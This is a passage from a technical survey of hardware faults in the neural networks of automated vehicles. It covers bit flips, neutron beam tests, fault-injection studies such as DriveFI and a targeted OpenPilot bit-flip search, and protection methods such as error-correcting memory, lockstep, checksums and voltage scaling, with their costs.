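Some bit flips outside the weights persist too. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an image classifier that ran on a programmable chip in a proton beam. In one batch of 100 images, it classified the first 61 correctly, then misclassified the remaining 39 as "bird". The error lasted nearly a second and raised no alarm. The researchers concluded that it lay in some part of the accelerator's state that does not refresh between images.

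A permanent fault, such as a memory cell that always reads 0, remains even after the computer rewrites the data. A permanent fault in a multiplier can corrupt every calculation that uses that multiplier, in every frame. Ageing can produce such faults gradually. Worn transistors switch more slowly, until a signal arrives too late and the circuit stores the wrong value. At first this may happen only when the chip is hot or the voltage is low, so the fault comes and goes before it becomes permanent.

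Research on hardware faults in neural networks concentrates on soft errors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that these errors dominate the error rates of commercial devices. None of the experiments below wears out a chip, but some imitate a permanent fault by repeating an error over many frames.

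### One flipped bit in two number formats

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits form a whole number E, and the value is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do much less damage:

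| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Many car chips use 8-bit integers instead, which store each weight as a whole number of equal steps from −128 to 127. Flipping a single bit changes the weight by at most 128 steps, about half the range. If 64 steps stand for 0.5, flipping the top bit gives −0.5, which is wrong but no larger than an ordinary weight.

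Bit flips can still cause errors in networks with integer weights, because accelerators add up the products in wider registers. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated single flips inside an 8-bit accelerator. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the classification. Flips in the 32-bit registers that accumulate the sums changed it in up to 25% of cases for a simple network that reads handwritten digits, and in up to 2.5% for a convolutional network on the same task. For a similar convolutional network that classifies small colour photographs, they changed it in up to 30% of cases. That network classified only 70.8% of the photographs correctly even without flips, and the researchers think its narrow margins made it more sensitive to them.

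### Beam tests

Waiting for natural neutrons to hit a chip would take too long. ChipIR, a facility in England, produces a neutron beam with energies similar to those of atmospheric neutrons, at nearly a billion times the natural rate. One minute in the beam corresponds to about 1,844 years at ground level, according to *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025).

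The chip runs a network repeatedly in the neutron beam, and a computer outside the beam compares each output with the correct one. Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the cross-section, which is the chip's effective target area. Multiplying the cross-section by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour and by a billion hours gives the failure rate in FIT.

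Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested the Coral, a low-power Google accelerator that calculates with 8-bit integers. They counted every wrong output, then checked which ones changed the result. For a detector, this meant a different number or class of objects, or a box that overlapped the correct one by less than half. Their cross-sections correspond to these rates at sea level:

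| Network | Task | Any wrong output | Share that changes the result | Changed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.1 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.2 FIT |
| MobileNet v2 | Detection | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 5 FIT |
| MobileDet | Detection | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The two detectors produce wrong outputs equally often, but MobileDet's detections change about seven times as often as the other's. The researchers attribute this to MobileDet's smaller output, in which each number counts for more. Most errors are harmless because they are tiny. In tests of single convolutions, the basic operation of these networks, 91% of the wrong values were off by exactly one step.

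The hardware behind an ASIL D safety goal may have at most 10 FIT in total, so MobileDet's 34 FIT alone would exceed the limit. The comparison is rough, because a changed detection in one frame rarely violates a safety goal. The Coral is also not a car part, and its input buffers have no error correction. Still, an accelerator like this would need extra protection, or evidence that later steps keep its errors from violating the safety goal, before it could support an ASIL D function.

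GPU results are harder to compare with the target. In *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested two data-centre GPUs but published only relative rates, because the absolute ones are commercially sensitive. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent wrong outputs in every network they tried. On the newer GPU, 21% to 27% of the wrong outputs of YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, changed the detection.

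The experiments on the older GPU also compared runs with error-correcting memory on and off. For every 100 wrong outputs that the detector YOLOv1 produced without correction, 8 changed the detection. Correction reduced the 100 wrong outputs to 21, but about 13 of those (61%) changed the detection. For another detector, Faster R-CNN, the corresponding number of changed detections fell from 5 to about 3. Error correction repaired flipped bits in memory, which the network mostly tolerates anyway, but it does not cover faults in the schedulers and arithmetic units, which often corrupt many values at once.

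Chipmakers run such tests too. Nvidia uses the measured error rates to decide how much error-correcting logic a design needs, according to *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024).

A beam test gives a realistic error rate but does not show which part of the chip a neutron hit. Coelho and colleagues partly solved this problem for vision transformers on the Coral. They ran pieces of the network separately in the beam, recorded the wrong intermediate results, and later fed these into the complete network. The transformer layers had the most errors, but these rarely changed the classification. Errors in the small first step, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, changed the classification in 15% to 20% of cases.

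Experience in operation gives weaker evidence. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports on an Nvidia Jetson computer aboard a spacecraft. Checks of stored data six and twelve months after launch found no corrupted files. The operators also saw no sign of radiation effects in their experiments, but they did not test the GPU's arithmetic.

### How realistic is a simulated fault?

Fault injection in software is much cheaper than beam time. A tool stops the program at a chosen instruction, changes a value, and lets the program continue, so researchers know exactly where each fault began. But they have to decide how the fault changes the value, and the usual choice, flipping a single bit, can be misleading.

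In the longer version of their GPU study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that YOLOv3 missed or misidentified objects 8.66 times as often in the beam as with single-bit fault injection. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and one fault in the circuit that manages a group can corrupt all 32 threads. When the researchers imitated this by changing values across a whole group, the simulated rate came close to the rate measured in the beam.

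*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of a production-class GPU at the level of logic gates, which took more than three million simulator hours and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENFOR-SA* that one flipped register can corrupt several outputs in neural accelerators too. Their tool simulates only the affected part of the calculation in hardware detail and runs the rest as ordinary software, so it is on average only 6% slower than injecting faults in software alone.

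A single bit flip is a reasonable model of a soft error in a stored weight but a poor model of a fault in the circuits that do the calculations. Studies that use it for those circuits probably understate the harm.

### DriveFI and the search for dangerous faults

A changed detection can cause harm only if it changes how the car moves. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) traced the effects of faults through to the motion of a simulated car. Their tool, DriveFI, worked with two complete driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0.

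They first ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks. Of these, 2,400 flipped bits in the results of GPU instructions while DriveAV was driving. Others corrupted the outputs of software modules, such as the distance to an obstacle. None of the 5,000 produced a safety hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within one metre of an obstacle ahead or straying 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. About 1.9% of the GPU flips silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. The researchers expected backup systems to handle those cases but did not test this.

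They give several reasons why the driving system masks so many faults. It recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong value has little time to affect the car before fresh sensor data replace it. Perception combines several sensors and tracks objects from frame toframe, so one bad frame does not make the system lose an obstacle. A controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. Most moments of a drive are also not dangerous, and a brief burst of throttle on an empty road does no harm.

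This protection weakens when an error persists. In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, and the system then braked until it had lost the extra speed. In an Apollo run, a fault of the same length occurred when the car no longer had time to stop.

The researchers then looked for single faults that could cause a hazard. They defined the safety margin as

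δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. They considered 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle, at each of the 2,400 frames of a driving scenario. That makes 98,400 candidates, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days.

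Instead, they trained a *Bayesian network*, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving system depends on others. The search goes through a recorded fault-free drive frame by frame. At each frame it sets one variable to a faulty value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and uses the model to predict the car's speed and heading one step later. The equations of motion then give the new stopping distance. If the margin has disappeared, the search adds the fault to a list for full simulation. Because each prediction needs only a short calculation, the search covered three Apollo scenarios in under four hours.

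It selected 561 faults from the 295,200 candidates in the three scenarios. Jha and colleagues compare the 561 with 98,400 candidates, but that is the number for only one scenario. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) proved hazardous. Nearly all of these hazards were collisions with a pedestrian.

The 460 faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typical examples were frames in which a pedestrian first entered the system's list of objects or the car began to brake. One scenario had no critical frames because no other vehicle was in the car's lane. The search most often selected faults in the throttle command (24%), the input to the smoothing controller (18%) and the obstacle's class after sensor fusion (15%).

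These results do not show how often a hardware fault would have such an effect. The researchers wrote extreme values directly into the module outputs, and a particle strike may rarely produce exactly those values. They also injected the random GPU bit flips into DriveAV but ran the search on Apollo, so the two experiments differ in the driving system as well as in how the faults were chosen.

### Two flipped bits in OpenPilot

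A study from April 2026, *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*, searched for harmful faults inside the neural network itself. It flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and ran the system in the CARLA simulator. One network in OpenPilot estimates the lanes, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path, so a corrupted weight can affect both speed and steering.

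To find the bits, they gave each weight w a score of (g × w)², where g measures how much the error in the predicted path changes when w changes slightly. They kept the 100 weights with the highest scores and flipped one candidate bit at a time in them. For each flip, they ran the network on recorded driving data and measured how far the predicted path moved in the unwanted direction, for example to the left. They kept the most damaging flip and repeated the search for a second bit. The chosen bits were mostly sign and exponent bits, as the 0.5 example would suggest.

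Simple rules determined when to introduce the flips. Faults that cause acceleration began when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and was about 2.5 seconds or less behind it. Steering faults began when the car was above a certain speed and near the edge of its lane.

The researchers tested five types of fault in four scenarios and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs. The car started at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. Depending on the scenario, the road curved, the vehicle ahead slowed down or stopped, or another car cut in.

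| Bits | Moment | Unsafe gap ahead | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | By rule | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| By search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| By search | By rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits are corrupted matters far more than when, although good timing cut the time until a hazard arose from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. Faults that steered the car to the right led to a hazard in only 1.3 seconds, which would leave even an attentive driver little time to react.

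The comparison with random injection is less fair than it looks, because the random tests flipped only sign bits. Flipping a sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5 but cannot produce a value as large as 10³⁸. If the tests had drawn two bits at random from all 32 positions, they would have included a top exponent bit about 6% of the time and might have caused more hazards. The study's claim of 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best baseline has the same weakness, since that baseline also flipped only sign bits.

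A bigger problem with the fault model is that standard error-correcting memory would usually correct its double flips, which the researchers chose because they escape such correction. This memory adds check bits to each word of data, typically 64 bits long, so that it can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. The search picks its two bits one after the other from 100 weights scattered through the network, so they will usually lie in different words, and the memory would correct both. If they shared a word, the memory would detect the error and raise an alarm. In the simulation, the network carries on with the corrupted weights and no alarm is raised. The results therefore apply to memory without this protection, or to a system that ignores the alarm.

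The main tests also used OpenPilot 0.8.9, which dates from 2021. The researchers repeated two scenarios with version 0.10.3, whose redesigned network stores its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768. The selected flips still caused an unsafe gap in 35% of runs and a lane departure in 50%, so the newer network is vulnerable too.

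### Faults on real embedded hardware

DriveFI and the OpenPilot study ran the driving software on ordinary workstations. A car's embedded computer is slower and has different timing, which can change what a fault does. A *hardware-in-the-loop* test runs the driving software on the embedded computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data and moves the virtual car.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used a test bench of this kind. A workstation runs CARLA and sends camera images over Ethernet to an Nvidia Jetson computer, which processes them ten times a second and returns control commands. The bench can delay or drop camera frames, shift the cameras out of alignment, and flip bits in the Jetson's processor and GPU. The following figures show how often a modular driving system completed its manoeuvre on the bench:

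| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

At ten frames a second, a drop rate of 10% removes one frame a second on average. The car can usually manage with slightly old information when following another vehicle, but when overtaking it needs to know where the other vehicles are at each moment. Nearly half the overtaking attempts failed. A drop rate that looks acceptable in easy driving may therefore be unacceptable in another manoeuvre.

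Bit flips did the most damage in the control module, less in planning and least in perception. DriveFI's search favoured the throttle and the controller input for much the same reason, since little or nothing after them could absorb an error. But the bench put the same number of flips into each module. Perception usually does far more calculation than control, so in a real car it would probably receive more of the faults, and a ranking by risk would have to account for that.

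Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to produce such tests faster. They trained a language model to turn an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault into a test program. About 89% of its programs for the modular system compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a model without this training. They estimate that preparing the tests for one type of fault takes ten minutes instead of 12 hours. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the bench did at high drop rates, but the percentages differed. For overtaking, success fell from 94.83% to 62.33%, less than on the bench. These tests can help engineers find weak spots, but they are not accurate enough to measure a failure rate.

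### What can random and targeted injection show?

The rate at which hardware faults lead to hazards is

R = Σ r(f) · h(f)

where r(f) is how often fault f occurs and h(f) is the probability that it causes a hazard. Beam tests help to measure r. Random injection estimates the average of h, as long as the injected faults resemble those that occur in reality.

None of the 2,400 GPU bit flips in DriveFI caused a hazard. By the rule of three, at most 0.125% of such flips are hazardous, with 95% confidence. If the GPU suffered 1,000 of them per billion hours, the hazard rate would be at most 1.25 FIT. Lowering this bound to 0.1 FIT would take 30,000 runs without a hazard, or about 104 days of simulation at five minutes per run. The bound holds only for the three motorway scenarios tested and for faults that flip one or two bits.

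Targeted injection finds faults with a high h. One confirmed case is enough to disprove a claim that no single fault can endanger the car, and it shows engineers which part to protect. But targeted injection does not measure how often such faults occur. Nobody knows how many of OpenPilot's 53 billion possible double flips are as harmful as the selected ones, so the 76% lane-departure rate cannot be converted into departures per hour of driving.

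The two DriveFI results are compatible. The 460 hazardous faults were about one in 640 of the candidates, so even if all 5,000 random injections had come from the same list, they would have been likely to produce only about eight hazards. Nearly half of the injections were also bit flips in the GPU, most of which changed nothing.

Jha and colleagues suggest combining the methods by injecting random faults only in the frames that the search marked as critical. Those frames made up less than 1% of the three drives, so engineers could reach the same bound with roughly a hundredth of the runs. This works only if the search found every dangerous frame, and it may miss some because it uses a simplified model of the driving system.

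## Where should protection against hardware faults go, and what does it cost?

Engineers can protect everything in hardware, but running three copies of a driving computer nearly triples its power consumption. Defences at higher layers use fewer resources but let more faults through, so most designs combine several defences. The best place for the next defence is usually wherever it removes the most dangerous faults for the time, energy and chip area it uses.

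### Memory, lockstep and duplicate hardware

Error-correcting memory typically needs 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, which makes it an eighth larger. On each read, a circuit recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows its position, and the circuit flips it back. This method suits a network's stored weights but doesn't correct faults in the arithmetic units.

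Lockstep protects a processor by running the same instructions on two cores, often a few clock cycles apart, and comparing their outputs. The delay makes a dip in the supply voltage unlikely to cause the same error in both cores, because it hits them at different points in the program. A mismatch reveals an error but not which core made it, so the computer has to repeat the work or switch to a fallback. Triple modular redundancy uses three copies, so a voter can take the majority result and continue without delay. Neither method helps with functional insufficiencies, because if a network cannot recognise a pedestrian, every copy of it will miss the pedestrian.

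Tesla's Full Self-Driving chip already contains a second copy of all its processing logic, and Nvidia's Orin can run a complete duplicate in lockstep, according to *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024). Duplication takes at least twice the chip area, and triplication at least three times (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, *Safe-NEureka*, 2026).

Their own accelerator, designed for satellites, reduces this overhead by making the duplication optional. Its calculating units are split into two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of a network. In redundancy mode, both do the same work, one slightly later than the other, and the hardware recovers if their results differ. The controller is small, but a fault in it can ruin the whole calculation, so it is always triplicated. In simulated fault injection, redundancy mode cut the number of faulty runs by 96%. The protection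 adds 15% to the area. Redundancy mode lowers throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, while performance mode lowers them by only 5% and 11%.

A satellite can use the slow mode to avoid collisions and the fast mode to sort pictures of clouds. A car would benefit less from switching modes, because its heaviest workload, perception, is safety-critical and runs all the time.

### Checks inside the network

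Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can verify a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the computer multiplies two small matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The computer can also get these sums by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the result: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row of C adds up to 45 instead of 41, which reveals the error. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, computing the product takes a billion multiplications and the check only a million.

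With integers, the two sums agree exactly unless something has gone wrong. Floating-point rounding causes small differences even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) notes that the classical formula for this tolerance fails for large matrices in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Khosla instead measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications and set the tolerance to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. A car that performs 100 multiplications per frame, at ten frames a second, would then get a false alarm about every 17 minutes. That rate is tolerable if the computer responds to an alarm by repeating one multiplication, but not if it responds by stopping the car.

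At this setting, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. The low-bit flips changed a value by about 3% at most, so a network would probably tolerate them. The missed exponent flips are more worrying, although a flip that makes one number smaller can easily disappear in the rounding noise of a sum of 4,096 numbers. Khosla injected all these faults into finished results, but also cites a less encouraging study of faulty production machines, in which a checksum at 32-bit precision failed to flag silent corruption on 14 of 15.

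A checksum can also miss a corrupted weight. If B is already wrong when the check starts, both calculations use the wrong B and agree. Storing the row sums of the weights in advance prevents this. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build the check into the weights themselves, for example by adjusting them so that a layer's outputs before the activation function always add up to zero. A different total indicates an error in the stored weights or the calculation. Detection takes only one sum, but correction requires solving an optimisation problem, which may take too long to finish between two camera frames. Lu, Cho and colleagues tested the method only on small image sets.

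Limits on activation values add even less overhead. An activation is the value that a neuron passes to the next layer. ReLU passes on positive values of any size, so a single flipped exponent bit can produce a huge value that overwhelms the calculations in later layers. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks bounded activation functions above ReLU for this reason. Engineers can also record each layer's normal range on fault-free data and cut off values outside it. This does not restore the correct value or catch errors within the normal range, such as 0.5 turning into −0.5.

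### Repeating the work and checking the command

Running the software twice and comparing the results catches many transient faults without extra hardware, but it does not catch a corrupted weight or a permanently faulty multiplier, because both runs produce the same wrong result.

Wan and colleagues compared this with other defences on Autoware, an open-source driving system. They injected bit flips into the processors, assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, and measured how often an error reached the system's final output.

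| Protection | Delay | Extra computing energy | Errors reaching the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | – | 46.5% |
| Outlier checks on the modules | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
| Running everything twice | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three computers with a vote | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
| Saved states on duplicated hardware | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| Mixed protection | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

Using three computers adds no delay but raises the power from 175 to 473 watts. Regularly saving the program's state, so that the last good copy can be restored, works well in data centres but is too slow for a vehicle. Even at 20 km/h, it increases the distance the vehicle needs to avoid an obstacle from 5 to 7.6 metres.

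The outlier checks compare each output with recent ones and replace or recalculate a value that jumps. They work well for perception, where consecutive frames are similar. They often do harm when applied to the final command, because an emergency stop is also a sudden jump. In one of the last control modules, 97.3% of the cases where this protection failed were false alarms. A check on the final command therefore needs a better criterion than smoothness, such as whether the car can physically carry out the command or whether the command conflicts with an obstacle ahead.

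The mixed design uses outlier checks for sensing, perception and localisation, and duplicated hardware with saved messages for planning and control. The last control modules are the most sensitive, with up to 80% of the errors injected into them reaching the output, but each runs in less than 0.1 milliseconds, so running a second copy adds very little computation. This advantage would be smaller in a car like the one Saito and colleagues describe, where the planner is a neural network.

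The experiment does not establish Wan and colleagues' claim that this resilience can satisfy ASIL D. The target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, but injections in which no error got through show only that the fraction of errors that get through is probably below some limit.

### From 1,000 FIT to 0.4

To compare a design with the target, engineers multiply the raw fault rate by the fraction that gets past each stage. Suppose a driving computer has 1,000 FIT of raw faults. The hardware lets 20% of them through, 10% of those change the network's output, and 2% of the changed outputs create a hazard:

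1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4 FIT

This computer would use 4% of the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows. Halving any of the three fractions halves this failure rate, so it makes sense to spread protection across layers and let engineers improve whichever fraction is easiest to reduce.

The figures are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to errors in them:

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
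|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.4 FIT |
| Every fraction is three times as high | 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.06 | 10.8 FIT |
| Escaped faults change the output more often | 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.02 | 2.4 FIT |
| They are also more likely to create a hazard | 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 | 12 FIT |

Each fraction must refer to the faults that got past the previous stage, and the last two rows describe an easy way to get this wrong. Engineers who measure the 10% by flipping random bits in memory are mostly measuring faults that error correction would have removed. The faults that escape correction may do more damage. In the GPU beam tests, the share of wrong outputs that changed one detector's result rose from 8% to 61% once the memory had error correction.

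Faults and dangerous situations can also coincide. Suppose a car spends a tenth of its time in dense traffic, where the chip is hot and heavily loaded. The raw rate is 5,500 FIT there and 500 elsewhere, and 11% of changed outputs are hazardous there against 1% elsewhere. The averages are still 1,000 FIT and 2%, but the hazard rate is now

0.20 × 0.10 × (0.1 × 5,500 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 500 × 0.01) = 1.3 FIT

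or more than three times the original estimate. Neutrons do not depend on traffic, but errors caused by heat or low voltage might.

Defences can also overlap. Two mechanisms that each stop 90% of dangerous faults let 1% through if they work independently, but 10% if they stop the same faults, which is no better than one mechanism alone. Checksums and activation limits overlap in this way, since both catch large errors and miss small ones. Testing each defence separately does not show how much they overlap, so engineers have to inject faults into the complete, protected system.

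### Searching the combinations

Even a single accelerator has too many combinations of protection settings to test by hand, so *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to search them. The program chooses what share of the neurons to treat as important, judged by how strongly each affects the output, and how many of the highest bits to triplicate in important and ordinary neurons. It also chooses the size of a separate unit that recalculates the important neurons, and restricts how the network scales its numbers, which reduces the circuitry that needs protection.

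The search looks for the design with the smallest chip area that keeps the loss of speed below 10% and the accuracy loss from faults below 3% or 5%, depending on the fault rate. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs evaluated so far and uses it to pick the next one to try. If one level of bit protection is too weak, the search also skips every lower level, since those would be too weak as well.

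For two image classifiers, the search marked only 5% of the neurons as important. It triplicated the top two or three bits in those neurons and only the top bit in the rest. This added less than 5% to the area of the calculating units when the accuracy requirement was loose, but more than 40% when it was strict. Repeating the calculations in the sensitive layers, instead of triplicating bits, needed no extra hardware but nearly doubled the running time. All selective protection depends on identifying the sensitive parts correctly, and *ESupNNet* (2026) warns that this requires a statistically accurate fault-injection campaign.

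### AFarePart and RAPID-DNN

If a computer has several accelerators, engineers can also choose which one runs each layer of the network. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers of image classifiers between two accelerator designs, the energy-saving Eyeriss and the faster SIMBA. An evolutionary search starts with 60 random assignments and improves them over 60 generations by recombining and altering the better ones. For each assignment, it estimates delay and energy and injects faults to measure the loss of accuracy. The search produces a set of assignments in which reducing delay, energy or accuracy loss would increase at least one of the other two, and the designer picks one.

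A follow-up by the same group, *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), first injects faults into one layer at a time to find the two or three most sensitive ones. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, faults in the second layer alone cost 58 percentage points of accuracy. The search then tests these layers more often than the others. Both studies compared their assignments with those of CNNParted, a tool that considers only delay and energy. These are the results for the three networks they have in common:

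| Method | Network | Accuracy under faults, CNNParted → new method | Change in delay | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFarePart | AlexNet | 41.5% → 69.2% | +14% | −12% |
| AFarePart | SqueezeNet | 38.2% → 61.8% | +17% | +40% |
| AFarePart | ResNet18 | 70.5% → 81.2% | +2% | +7% |
| RAPID-DNN | AlexNet | 13.5% → 17.2% | +10% | +10% |
| RAPID-DNN | SqueezeNet | 23.6% → 42.1% | +15% | +9% |
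| RAPID-DNN | ResNet18 | 64.0% → 79.7% | +1% | +1% |

Across all its tests, AFarePart increased delay by about 9.7% and energy by about 4.3%. RAPID-DNN gained 9.81 percentage points on average over five networks, with 2.38% more delay and 3.34% more energy. These averages are low because they are calculated from totals over all the networks, so the largest network dominates and hides the higher overhead for SqueezeNet. Neither method's figures include the time and energy needed to move data between the accelerators.

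The fault models are a bigger weakness. AFarePart flips only the four lowest bits of 16-bit numbers, each with a probability of 20%, on the theory that small errors add up. When RAPID-DNN flipped one of the same four bits in 10% of the numbers, average accuracy stayed at 80.38% with either method, and AlexNet lost no accuracy. AFarePart corrupts about 59% of the numbers, which may explain part of the difference, but RAPID-DNN's later result still casts doubt on the theory.

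The RAPID-DNN figures in the table come from flipping a random bit in 10% of the numbers. For AlexNet's 61 million weights, that means about six million errors, whereas a neutron usually causes one or a few. At 1%, the gain over CNNParted was only 0.5 to 1.3 points. RAPID-DNN also gives no separate fault rates for the two accelerators, and the injection procedure it describes treats a layer the same wherever it runs. If the procedure works as described, moving a layer should not change the accuracy. The layer rankings are useful for protecting a network selectively, but the benefit of moving layers needs to be tested on two real chips with measured fault rates.

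### Voltage, energy and errors

Protection usually uses extra energy, but it can also save energy by letting a system tolerate the errors that occur at lower voltage. The energy of each switching operation in a chip is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31%. But lower voltage slows transistors, as ageing does, so some results arrive too late and the circuit stores wrong values. The highest bits of a sum are usually the last to be ready, because they wait for carries from all the lower bits, so the first errors to appear are often large.

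*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines measures at three layers to do this. Its main test was on JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The agent's planner, a language model with about eight billion parameters, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, a much smaller network, chooses each action based on the screen image.

The planner began to fail when about two in 100 million bits were wrong, while the controller kept working with up to about one in 10,000 wrong. The planner runs rarely, so one bad plan can mislead the agent for hundreds of steps, whereas the controller can correct a bad action in the next step. The planner also contains a few unusually large values. Its normalisation steps rescale all values together, so a fault that adds another large value distorts the rest.

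The circuit measure is a row of comparators at the accelerator's output that sets any value outside the valid range to zero. It adds 0.08% to the chip area and 0.10% to the power. With one wrong bit in 100,000, it raised the planner's success rate at making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%.

The measure applied to the model rotates the planner's internal values, which spreads large values across several smaller ones. For example, the rotation turns the pair (8, 0) into (5.7, 5.7), a vector of the same length with no outlier. Xie and colleagues build the rotation into one set of weights and its reversal into the next, so the network's answers stay the same and the rotation takes no extra time. Because the rotated values span a smaller range, the comparators can use tighter limits.

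The application measure adjusts the controller's voltage every five steps. A small extra network predicts the entropy of the controller's next choice, which is low when one action is clearly best and high when many are acceptable. The voltage goes up when the controller needs exact actions, such as when chopping a tree, and down when it doesn't, such as when searching for one. The predictor itself always runs at full voltage.

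At 0.75 volts without protection, the agent almost never succeeded. The comparators raised the success rate to 71% of its error-free level, and adding the rotation raised it to 97%. Xie and colleagues then looked for the lowest voltages that preserved the success rate in eight tasks. Computational energy fell by 40.6% on average, with the comparators contributing 11.1 percentage points, the rotation 18.8 and the voltage control 10.7. With memory access included, the whole chip used 29.5% to 37.3% less energy, depending on the network.

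On two of the tasks, the combination used about a third less energy than the best existing method. Duplication was reliable but at least doubled the computation. Checksums stopped saving energy below 0.85 volts, because errors became so frequent that correcting them used up the saving. In four robot control systems, the measures also reduced energy use by an average of 50.7% for planners and 39.3% for controllers.

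### What a car would have to show

The Minecraft agent can take up to 12,000 steps per task and try again after a mistake. Xie and colleagues ran each test at least 100 times, which is enough to compare success rates near 90% but gives almost no information about rare failures. For a car, tests would have to measure hazards in closed-loop driving.

The required level is extremely hard to meet because errors are no longer rare at low voltage. If a network calculates a million 24-bit results per frame and one bit in 10,000 is wrong, every frame contains about 2,400 errors. At ten frames a second, a limit of 10 FIT allows about three hazards in ten trillion frames. By the rule of three, showing this by driving alone would take 300 million failure-free hours. It is also doubtful whether errors that a designer accepts on purpose count as random hardware failures.

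The error rates would also have to come from real chips. Xie and colleagues derived theirs from circuit simulations and assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. A car's computer must work for many years in heat and frost, and ageing slows its transistors, so a voltage that is safe in a new car may be too low in an old one.

Entropy is also a questionable measure of danger on the road. In Minecraft, high entropy in the controller's output usually means that nothing important is happening. In a car, entropy may be high because the network can't classify a shape ahead that might be a pedestrian, and lowering the voltage then would be especially dangerous.

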